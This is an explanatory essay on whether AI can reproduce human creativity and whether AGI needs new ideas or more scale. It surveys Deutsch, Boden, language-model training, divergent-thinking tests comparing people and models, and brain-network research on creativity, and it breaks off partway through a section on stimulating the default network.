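# Whether AI can reproduce human creativity, and whether general intelligence needs new ideas or more scale

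## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that could learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people do. AI systems already write software and produce mathematical proofs, and researchers disagree about what still separates them from AGI. Much of the disagreement is about creativity, which for now can mean the ability to come up with things that are both new and good. It is also about the curiosity and motivation that lead people to look for such things.

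Two claims, one about knowledge and one about engineering, are often made together in this debate. The first is that nobody understands human creativity well enough to reproduce it in a machine. The second is that more computing power and data won't produce AGI without an idea that nobody has had yet. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, holds both. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He still thought AGI was possible, because a general-purpose computer can in principle imitate any physical object, including a brain, and he found it plausible that only one idea was missing.

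One claim can be true without the other, though. Natural selection produced creative minds without anyone understanding creativity, so a developer can admit that creativity is a mystery and still expect a big enough training run to produce it. The best-known argument in this direction is computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the lesson is that general methods running on brute computation usually beat attempts to recreate human thinking.

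A theory of creativity can also lead someone to conclude that scale will fail. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that people arrive at new concepts because the human mind keeps updating a graph of concepts. A language model's structure stays fixed after training, so he wants to combine the model with a system that manipulates explicit symbols. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, holds roughly the opposite view. In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, he treats intelligence as the ability to hit tiny, valuable targets in enormous search spaces, and says existing systems are close to surpassing humans at it.

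| | AGI waits on a new idea | Present methods and more scale will do |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody understands creativity well enough** | Deutsch | A possible reading of Sutton's Bitter Lesson |
| **Creativity is understood, at least in outline** | Cao | Shapira, possibly |

Shapira defines intelligence rather than creativity, so he belongs in his box in the right-hand column only if creativity is a kind of search. Sutton, in the same column, is also an awkward fit, because he has long favoured machines that learn from their own experience over machines that learn from human text. Many people fit neither column. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for example, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer.

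### How developers make a current system

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers are random at the start of training, so the output is gibberish.

In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, developers run a huge body of text through the network, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really did come next:

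penalty = −ln *p*(actual next token | preceding text)

The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, which way a small change would have lowered the penalty, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. The developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs grammar or chemistry into the network. It learns them only to the extent that they help it predict the next token.

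A pretrained model continues text, but that alone doesn't make it useful. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever scored well. At first the scores came mostly from people, who rewarded the answers they liked. Increasingly, they come from programs that check the model's repeated attempts at programming tasks or mathematical problems. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

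In pretraining, the right answer is always something a person has already written, whereas automatic checking gives equal credit to any solution that passes, even one no person has written. This difference matters for creativity, but people dispute how far it lets a model go beyond its examples, because most of what the model has learned still comes from pretraining, and automatic checks are hard to find for open-ended situations where nobody can say which move deserved the reward.

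After training, developers normally freeze a model's weights. The model can use what it reads or works out during a task, but it doesn't learn lastingly from the experience as a person would. It can also spend more computation on an answer by writing out intermediate reasoning, trying several approaches or running programs to check its work. The software around the model, called the harness, controls how much of this work the model keeps, which can greatly affect its performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that discarded its reasoning after every move and 99.9% with one that kept it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

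"Scaling" means adding computation, data or parameters to a known method, either in training or while the system is answering. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI says in Khaama Press' *Nvidia Chief* that Astra's training run used more than 100,000 specialised chips. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on computation grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute".

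The third factor, better algorithms, blurs the contrast between ideas and scale, because better algorithms are themselves ideas. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gain to many small changes adding up, with a few large inventions such as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. If every such improvement counted as a new idea, the claim that AGI needs one would be trivially true. The claim is more interesting if "new idea" means a conceptual breakthrough, a new idea about how intelligence works or how a system can learn it, without which no amount of extra scale would produce AGI. Many researchers find a middle position natural, that a few specific technical advances are missing and none of them need change our understanding of the mind.

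### What counts as AGI

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s to a group of researchers who were looking for a book title, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate. The researchers wanted to return to the field's original ambition at a time when people called spam filters "artificial intelligence". A few years later they learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997.

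Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, a threshold from a scale that DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. That scale grades systems on what they can do, not how they do it, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* explains. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, which they measure by adapting psychologists' tests of human ability. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, focuses instead on how efficiently a system learns.

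There is a mathematical version too. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ runs over every computable environment with a reward attached, V is the reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Nobody can calculate the whole measure exactly, but it shows how creativity fits into a purely behavioural definition. The formula has no separate term for creativity, so inventing something counts only through the reward it brings.

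Deutsch uses a different kind of standard. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he says that a program lacking even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would by definition not be an AGI, and that the ability that sets people apart is creating new explanations.

The argument depends heavily on which of these definitions is used. On Deutsch's definition, the two claims are nearly the same, because an AGI must create explanations, and if nobody can reproduce that ability, nobody can build an AGI. On OpenAI's definition, they are quite separate, because the word "most" leaves room for a system that does nearly all paid work and never has an original thought. On a behavioural definition, the engineering claim may already be out of date. A commentary in *Nature* declared early in 2026 that language models already had enough breadth and depth to count. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion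 of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replied that engineers design these systems to produce the signs of intelligence, so using the same signs to judge them is circular. That objection is fair when the evidence is fluent conversation, but much weaker when it is a mathematical proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced.

The launch of Astra in September 2026 made the confusion public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Legg thought any declaration premature. He kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal"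 AGI by 2028 (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*).

### From Lovelace to language models

The argument about machine originality began before anyone had built a computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She thought it might one day compose elaborate music, but only once someone had worked out the rules of harmony in a form it could follow.

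Alan Turing answered her in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that machines surprised him very often, because knowing a set of facts or instructions doesn't mean seeing everything that follows from them. He expected critics to object that the creative act lay in his own surprise and did the machine no credit, and he pointed out that they could say the same when another person surprised him.

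Surprise only partly answers Lovelace, since dice can surprise us too. Turing gives a better answer at the end of the paper, where he proposes building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. He noted that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine. Lovelace had assumed that people must know how to order a machine to do something, and a machine that learns avoids that condition.

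For decades, most of the field still built machines that followed explicit instructions, as Lovelace had described. In the 1970s, researchers interviewed doctors about how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. These rules left out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. Neural networks, which date from the 1950s, took over once there was enough computation and data to train big ones.

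That success revived the old argument in a new form. Deutsch had written in 2012 that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. Deutsch (2019) objected that Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, can choose among existing guesses or fine-tune them but cannot produce a new one. This objection also applies to machines that learn. Some people within the field also doubt that scale is enough. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models won't lead to human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the "age of scaling" is over and a new age of research has begun. By June 2026, chatbots were helping amateurs solve decades-old problems in mathematics, and Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) asked whether the new models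 do the same thing as the old ones, only with more data, or something different in kind.

### Three senses of "understood"

Lovelace and Turing partly disagreed over what a person must know about a thing before making a machine do it. "Understanding" the thing could mean being able to *describe* it (say what it is and what goes on when it happens), to *predict* it (say beforehand when it will happen or what will result), or to *build* it.

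None of these guarantees the others. Seismologists can describe an earthquake in detail but can't predict when the next one will happen. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from cycles in their records, without needing to know that the Earth's shadow causes them. Breeders produced new kinds of dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

Language models show the same gaps. Developers can build them and predict fairly well how far a larger training run will lower the penalty described above, but they cannot predict everything the resulting model will be able to do. They can only partly describe what goes on inside. Transformer reports two experiments in which models predicted very well but differed in how accurately they represented the world. In one, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its internal activity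 represented the board, which they had never shown it. In the other, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, yet the map researchers recovered from them was full of nonsensical routes.

So "nobody understands creativity" could mean that nobody can say what happens in a person who has a new idea, that nobody can predict who will have one, or that nobody can make a machine that has them. The evidence for each is different, and the third is ambiguous because there are two ways to build such a machine. An engineer can write a specification and build to match it, as with a bridge, or can set up a process of trial and selection and keep what it produces, as the breeder does. Deutsch has the first way in mind when he says that what distinguishes human brains "cannot be specified" as other attributes of programs can, a passage from the full version of his essay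 quoted in a LessWrong post on *Creative blocks*. People who believe training can produce creativity can agree with him, because they have no specification for it and don't believe they need one.

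## What creativity means and how it is measured

Since the 1950s, psychologists have generally defined something as creative if it is both new and valuable, though the exact words vary. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger's definition, which Franceschelli and Musolesi take as the standard in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), requires originality and effectiveness. Some writers add that it must also be surprising, much as patent offices reject inventions that would be obvious to anyone skilled in the field.

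In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. Whoever was second still had to invent it, so his idea was psychologically creative but not historically creative. Boden thinks a theory of creativity has to explain the psychological kind. That seems right, since whether someone else had an idea first doesn't affect how a person came up with it.

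"Valuable" is also ambiguous. Xie (2025), in *Human Creativity and AI*, follows the philosopher Berys Gaut in separating what is good from what is good of its kind. The standard definition of creativity requires only that something be good of its kind, as a sophisticated instrument of torture can be.

Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea arises. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Macbeth describes sleep as someone mending a frayed sleeve. Exploratory creativity searches within an accepted way of thinking, such as a style of painting or a theory of molecules, whose rules limit what anyone can produce. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules. Chemists had thought of organic molecules as strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings. When Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, he opened up a new branch of chemistry.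 Boden admits there is no sharp line between exploratory and transformational creativity, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. Somebody has to judge whether the change is deep enough to count as transformational.

Deutsch defines creativity much more narrowly, as the making of new explanations. He uses "explanation" to mean an account of what exists in the world and how and why it behaves as it does. A rule that only predicts well doesn't qualify, so the cycles the Babylonians used to predict eclipses wouldn't count.

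### Trying the definitions on hard cases

| | New and valuable? | Boden's kind | A new explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A random string of letters** | New, but rarely valuable | None | No |
| **A bedtime story** | Yes, to one family | Combinational | Probably not |
| **AlphaGo's move 37** | Yes | Disputable | No |
| **A new proof by known methods** | Yes | Exploratory | Only if it shows why |
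| **General relativity** | Yes | Transformational | Yes |
| **The eye** | Yes, if no mind is required | None, strictly | No |

A string of forty random letters is almost certainly new, because there are about 4 × 10^56 possibilities. It is also worthless by itself, which is why definitions of creativity require more than novelty. But the string becomes valuable as a password because nobody would have thought of it, and the standard definition then seems to make a password generator creative. This is a good reason to add a third condition, either surprise (no particular random string surprises anyone) or a requirement about the process that produced the result.

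Boden would certainly count the bedtime story as creative, since one of her examples of everyday creativity is a parent singing a new song to a sleepy baby. It is less clear whether the story meets Deutsch's definition. A story about a dragon who is afraid of the dark explains nothing about the world, but inventing a dragon whose behaviour makes sense may well draw on the same ability that people use to explain what others do.

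Move 37 comes from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. In the second game, AlphaGo placed the game's 37th stone where professionals would hardly ever play at that stage. AlphaGo estimated from human games that a person would play there about one time in 10,000. Commentators suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

There is an argument for placing AlphaGo's move under each of Boden's three kinds of creativity. If the way of thinking is the rules of Go, AlphaGo explored it, since no rule changed. If it is the style in which professionals played, the move looks like transformation, because it broke with that style. Boden put a similar case, the unexpected moves of the chess computer Deep Blue, under combination. The taxonomy is therefore of limited help in judging machines. The move is clearly not creative under Deutsch's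 definition, because AlphaGo found it by searching ahead and estimating its chances of winning, and people had to work out afterwards why it was good.

A proof can show that a statement is true without showing why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly two thousand cases. The proof was new and valuable, but many mathematicians still didn't understand why four colours are enough. Deutsch could reasonably treat it differently from a proof that explains why, even if both use only known methods.

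General relativity passes every test of creativity. Einstein dropped the assumption that space and time are a fixed background and explained gravity as the effect of matter bending them.

The eye is the hardest case for a definition of creativity, because it works very well as an optical instrument and nothing like it existed before it evolved. If creativity is judged by its products, evolution is very creative. Boden's definition excludes evolution only because it requires a historically creative idea to also be new to the person who has it, and evolution isn't a person. Deutsch agrees that evolution creates knowledge, such as the knowledge of optics embodied in the eye's lens, but holds that it doesn't create explanations.

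Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish "functionalist" creativity, which depends only on the output, from "ontological" creativity, which also depends on the process and on who or what carried it out. They think nature, which produced the eye, is creative only in the functionalist sense, because no agent is at work. They say much the same of today's AI agents, which in their view lack motivation of their own, lasting learning from experience, and intentions. For many purposes, though, only the output matters. For example, how well a drug works doesn't depend on its inventor's inner life.

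### How to score ten words

Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied answers to an open-ended question. The quickest is the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which Olson, Nahas and colleagues introduced in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (2021) and tested on 8,914 people. Participants list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, without using proper nouns or technical terms.

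A program does the scoring. It looks up each word in GloVe, a table that gives every word a vector (a list of numbers) based on which other words tend to appear near it in a huge body of text. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three invented ones per word are enough to show the method:

cat = (1, 0, 0)

dog = (0.8, 0.6, 0)

thimble = (0, 0, 1)

The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. All of these vectors have length 1, so the cosine is what you get by multiplying the numbers position by position and adding up the results. For cat and dog it is 0.8, and for thimble with either animal it is 0. The distance between two words is 100 × (1 − cosine), which makes cat and dog 20 apart and the other two pairs 100 apart. The score is the average distance over all pairs:

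(20 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 73.3

If "dog" is replaced with "mercy", with the vector (0, 1, 0), all three pairs are 100 apart, so the score rises to 100. The usual version of the test uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. Most people score between 50 and 100.

It isn't obvious that the DAT has much to do with creativity. The argument that it does is that people who do well on it also tend to do well on older, slower tests of creativity. According to Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021), the DAT agreed with those tests at least as well as they agreed with one another. But Olson said that it measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

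The best-known older test is the alternative-uses task, which asks for as many uses as possible for a common object such as a brick. Building a house scores low, while using the brick as a paperweight scores higher. Human raters usually judge the answers, and their tastes differ. There are now automatic scorers, and *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between one of them and human raters. The same paper lists some studies in which people beat AI models at divergent thinking and others in which the models did better. Several of these studies had small human samples.

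### People against models

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of people and language models on the DAT. It included 100,000 people, half men and half women, spread evenly over five age groups, and each model answered 500 times. GPT-4 scored above the human average, Google's Gemini Pro roughly equalled it, and GPT-4-turbo, though released later, scored below GPT-4. The researchers then added models released up to June 2025. Several scored above the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people.

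Such a comparison is a bit unfair to the models, though news reports about it tend to say that the most creative people are still ahead. The researchers picked the top half of people by their scores on this very test, so those high scores are partly due to lucky lists. Selecting the top half of a model's 500 answers would raise its average too.

A model's ranking also depends heavily on which people it is compared with. With more randomness in its word choice, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, above 72% of the people in this study. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) had put GPT-4 above 96% of people. The human average was 76.95 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, an earlier comparison with GPT-4, and 80.86 among the 26,585 people in Zhuo, Tong and colleagues' *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns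 in Divergent Creativity* (2026). The difference between these two averages is more than half of the typical spread between individuals, easily enough to change whether people or a model score higher. Some of it may come from small differences in scoring.

Zhuo and colleagues studied how scale affects the score by testing 35 models, from 14 million parameters to 2.4 trillion, 700 times each. On average, a model with ten times the parameters scored about 1.5 points higher, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The same happened when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 films. This is evidence that increasing size alone brings smaller and smaller gains in whatever these scores measure. The shrinking gains may also reflect a limit of the test, since ten ordinary nouns can only be so unrelated.

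A worse problem with the DAT is that words chosen at random can score highly. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) had a computer draw nouns at random from a dictionary database. They scored the results using a newer set of word vectors that handles rare words better, and no family of models they tested beat the random nouns. As with the random string, the problem is that the DAT measures how far apart the words are but doesn't measure whether they are useful.

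Nakajima and colleagues address this by adding a cue. The model must name ten nouns that differ from one another but all relate to a word such as "unity". Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "coalition" and "inclusion". Random nouns now fail because they are unrelated to the cue. On this version of the test, the smaller families of models often scored as the most creative, while the more advanced ones stuck closer to the cue and gave less varied answers. The researchers suspect that training a model to be helpful makes its answers more fitting and less original.

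Tests with pictures give a different result from tests with words. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, showed abstract shapes to 27 artists and 26 other people, who imagined what the shapes might become and drew one of their ideas. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, worked from the same shapes, with either a basic instruction alone or one that also included a human participant's idea. A group of 255 people rated the images without knowing where they came from.

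The artists scored highest and the unaided generator lowest, and the gap between them was more than twice the gap between artists and non-artists. When given a human idea, the generator did about as well as the non-artists. So it could draw well enough for these raters but lacked ideas worth drawing. The study tested only one image generator, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the drawings. Its ratings showed no significant difference overall between the human and AI drawings, so a study that used only those ratings would have missed the main result.

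### The same answer every time

Scoring each list separately doesn't measure how much a model repeats itself across lists. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists. GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4%.

Some of this contrast comes from how the comparison was set up. It set lists from 100,000 people against lists from a single model, which answered the same question repeatedly with no memory of its earlier attempts. A person whose memory was wiped after each attempt might also repeat themselves a good deal. A fairer test would compare how much different models vary with how much different people do.

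Liwei Jiang and colleagues ran that test in *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best-paper award at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They asked each of 25 models, from several companies, for a metaphor about time fifty times. Most of the answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. Similar training data and tuning methods probably explain why separate models agree so closely, since lack of memory can't.

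A thousand writers who each ask a different chatbot for an original metaphor may all get the same one about a river. This matters a lot for historical creativity, but hardly at all to one person who wants one metaphor, and the river may even be new to them.

### When researchers carried out the ideas

In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared people and a language model on proposing research projects, a task closer to real creative work. They recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language technology. Some wrote proposals, and others reviewed a mix of human and AI proposals without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' and perhaps slightly less feasible. Here too, many of the model's ideas were alike, and only about 5% of the roughly 4,000 it produced on a topic were distinct.

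In the follow-up, published in 2025 as *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the team randomly assigned the proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and then wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing which ideas came from the AI. Scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

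The sample is small and the model is now two years old, so the ranking can't be treated as current. But the study shows what can go wrong with any test that judges ideas without trying them out. Expert reviewers read the proposals carefully and still overrated ideas that sounded fresh but worked less well in practice.

### What a high score shows

One can take the good scores at face value and conclude that the models are creative in the sense the tests have always measured. Psychologists have used these tests on people for decades, and dropping them as soon as a machine does well looks like special pleading. The models aren't just emitting arbitrary words, since every model's score dropped when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked for ten words without asking for different ones. Nor do the models have to match Shakespeare to count as creative. Boden repeats the AI pioneer Seymour Papert's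 warning against the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of calling AI a failure because it can't match heights of human thought that most people can't match either.

In 2009 Boden thought that combination was the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for a computer, although it is the easiest for people. Computers could easily join ideas, but they lacked the knowledge of the world needed to tell which combinations were worth having. One of the best programs of the time, JAPE, worked from a network of more than 30,000 words and produced riddles such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." Language models have since learned much of the missing knowledge from their training text.

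The other reading is that the scores leave out what matters about creativity. Someone who can multiply six-digit numbers in their head is probably good at mathematics, but a calculator that can do the same is not. Naming unrelated words could easily be a similar case. People find this hard, so success is some evidence of how widely their minds range, whereas a computer can do it by picking nouns at random. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raise this worry, noting that the tests rest on assumptions about human memory that may not hold for a language model.

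The second reading is stronger for the DAT, because a test on which a list of random nouns can score highly doesn't measure creativity in a machine, whatever it measures in people. The face-value reading holds up better when someone checks that the result is good as well as new. The raters of the drawings did this, and Si's reviewers did it more thoroughly. In studies with such checks, the older models tested mostly did worse than people.

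Neither reading covers the kind of creativity Deutsch has in mind. Boden remarks that psychologists who run experiments on creativity almost always study combination. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that today's agents can't achieve transformation, because a model of human language stays within what humans have already thought. But they concede that how to test for it is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem, and they suspect we would only find out when an agent did something like inventing a new geometry. Psychologists also can't measure how often volunteers come up with ideas like general relativity, so there is no human average to compare a model with.

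## How far science explains human creativity

Researchers have proposed theories of human creativity for decades, so anyone who claims that nobody understands it has to say what those theories leave out. It helps to separate three questions, as the neuroscientist David Marr did when he studied vision: what problem a system solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts run that procedure. A shop till, for example, solves the problem of adding up prices. Its procedure might be to add the digits from right to left and carry, and cogs or a chip run that procedure. Someone could know any one of these facts without knowing the others. The same three questions apply to a creative mind, where brain tissue runs the procedure.

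Researchers can state small creative problems fairly well, but large ones only roughly. A creative task calls for something new and good, and no rule determines what qualifies in the way that arithmetic determines the total of a list of prices. When psychologists ask people to think of uses for a brick, they can partly fill this gap by counting how many other people thought of the same use and asking whether it would work. Nobody can do this for scientific theories, because there is no list of possible theories to search and no agreed rule for picking the best one before the evidence is in.

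*Cultivating creativity*, a 2024 paper on creativity and prediction in the brain, describes creative products as relatively easy to define but the mechanisms behind them as still in dispute.

### Trial and error in the head

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thinking works much like natural selection, through a process he called "blind variation and selective retention". According to *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain*, he thought this process needed a way to introduce variation, a consistent way to select among the variants, and a way to preserve and reproduce the selected ones. Campbell drew heavily on the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had pictured ideas as atoms with hooks. In Poincaré's account, as described in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, hard preparatory work sets some of the atoms moving, they collide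 at random, and occasionally two hook together. The combinations are always related to the problem because the preparation determined which atoms were set moving.

The word "blind" in Campbell's theory has caused a lot of confusion. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued against the theory by comparing Galileo's discovery with a nonsensical thought he might have had instead, as if the theory gave both the same chance of success. *From Something Old to Something New* replies that Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who did most to develop the theory, never took "blind" to mean random. *Evolution, creativity, intelligence, and madness* explains that Simonton considers an idea blind to the extent that the thinker doesn't know beforehand how useful it will be.

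Most human creativity seems to rely on partly directed guesses, and *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought* reports a broad consensus that people's guesses are neither fully blind nor fully sighted. A thief who tries every number on a three-digit lock, starting from 000, is searching blindly. The order of the attempts isn't random, but it has nothing to do with which number opens the lock. If the thief knows the owner's birthday and starts there, the search is partly sighted.

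That's plausible, but a theory that allows any mixture of blind and sighted guessing is hard to prove wrong. Campbell's main prediction was that more attempts, and more varied ones, raise the chance of a useful innovation. Almost any theory in which success is uncertain would predict the same. Careers provide a better test. If creativity is mainly expertise, people's work should improve as they learn, whereas if luck plays a big part, their best work should tend to appear when they are producing most. *Theories of Creativity in Music* describes how Aaron Kozbelt tested these predictions on composers and found that the landmarks of their careers were hard to reconcile with either view. He thought they fitted better with the economist David Galenson's approach, which sorts creators into types.

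A bigger weakness is that the theory explains so little about the variation step. Campbell required some mechanism for producing new ideas, but colliding atoms or rolling dice would meet that requirement. The theory could still be a good explanation, since natural selection was a very good one even though Darwin didn't know where variation in animals came from. But because of this gap, nobody could use Campbell's theory by itself as instructions for having ideas.

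### How one idea leads to another

Associative theories of memory fill in part of the missing step. They treat memory as a network in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to think of. In the 1960s the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed that people differ in how steeply the strength of their associations falls from the most obvious to the less obvious. "Table" might bring up "chair" so strongly for one person that few other words come to mind, while for another "chair" is only slightly ahead of "negotiation" and "multiplication". The theory predicts that the second person will find it easier to join distant ideas.

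*Switching, fast and slow*, a 2025 study of how people search their memories, offers some support for this. People who more often made fast switches were better at finding a word that connects three others, as "star" connects "falling", "actor" and "dust". But this task itself requires people to jump between different meanings of the three words, so the result may mainly show that people who switch easily do well on tasks that require switching.

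A distant idea also isn't necessarily a good one, as shown by the random nouns that did so well on the Divergent Association Task. Researchers therefore usually add a second phase, in which people evaluate their ideas. *Brain plasticity in response to artistic and non-artistic training*, a February 2026 review of creativity training, still divides the creative process into generation and evaluation.

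Some evidence from the brain supports this division. *Semantic associative abilities and executive control functions predict novelty and appropriateness* reports that one set of brain connections predicted how novel people's ideas were, and a different set predicted how appropriate they were. However, the researchers used only two test objects, and they suspect that limitations of their method may explain why they found no connections common to both. So researchers have outlined the procedure (search memory, combine, evaluate, try again), but nobody has described it in enough detail for a person or a program to follow it and produce a new theory.

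### Two networks that usually take turns

Neuroscientists have looked for the brain networks that generate and evaluate ideas. The default mode network is a set of regions that are active when people daydream, remember or imagine. The executive control network is active when they concentrate on a demanding task. Usually one becomes less active as the other becomes more active. The leading proposal is that the default network generates ideas, a third network called the salience network selects promising ones and passes them on, and the executive network evaluates them. If this is right, creative people should be unusually good at using the default and executive networks together.

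Beaty, Kenett and colleagues tested this in *Robust prediction of individual creative ability from brain functional connectivity* (2018). They scanned the brains of 163 people who were thinking of unusual uses for objects. They then divided each brain into 268 regions and measured how closely activity in every pair of regions rose and fell together. Out of 35,778 pairs, they picked 224 whose connections were stronger in people with higher creativity scores.

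With that many pairs, roughly 180 would probably have passed the researchers' cut-off by luck. The real evidence is therefore how well the model did on people it had not learned from. The researchers built it from 162 people, predicted the score of the person they had left out, and repeated this for everyone. Then they tried the connections on three new groups. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for:

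| Group | People | Correlation | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, each person left out in turn | 163 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Austrian group, during a creative task | 39 | 0.35 | 12% |
| Second Austrian group, during a creative task | 54 | 0.28 | 8% |
| Chinese group, at rest | 405 | 0.13 | 2% |

These connections did not predict intelligence scores in the Chinese group, and they did not predict creativity when the researchers used scans from an uncreative task. This suggests that they are related to creative thinking in particular. But "robust" in the title is fair only if it means that the effect keeps turning up, because the connections don't account for most of the differences in creativity between people, even on these short tests. A separate set of connections that went with low scores in the original group did not hold up, and in the Chinese group it went with slightly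 higher scores.

A much larger study, *Dynamic switching between brain networks predicts creative ability* (2025), combined ten samples from five countries, 2,433 people in all. The researchers divided each scan into short windows and counted how often the two networks switched between working separately and working together (Beautiful Minds' *Creative Thinking and the Balanced Brain* explains the method in plain terms). The number of switches predicted divergent thinking but not general intelligence, and people whose brains balanced the two states did best at divergent thinking. Because the result draws on ten samples, the link is less likely to be a fluke of one laboratory. The study doesn't explain what passes between the networks when they work together. *Neural dynamics during the generation and evaluation of creative and non-creative ideas* (2025) calls the way the brain recruits them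 while generating and evaluating ideas "far from understood".

### Disrupting the default network

Correlations can't show that the default network helps to produce ideas. Surgeons can test this more directly when they operate on the brain of an awake patient, by using a small electric current to briefly disrupt tissue in the network.

Shofty, Gonen and colleagues (2022), in *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking*, stimulated the brains of 13 people who were having brain tumours removed. They aimed for the default network in nine patients and outside it in the other four. Each patient thought of uses for five objects without stimulation, then for five others with it. They came up with fewer uses during stimulation, but the uses were no less original, judging by how rare they were among the answers of 92 healthy adults. The study's test statistic implies that stimulation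 accounted for about 40% of the relevant variation within patients, a large effect.

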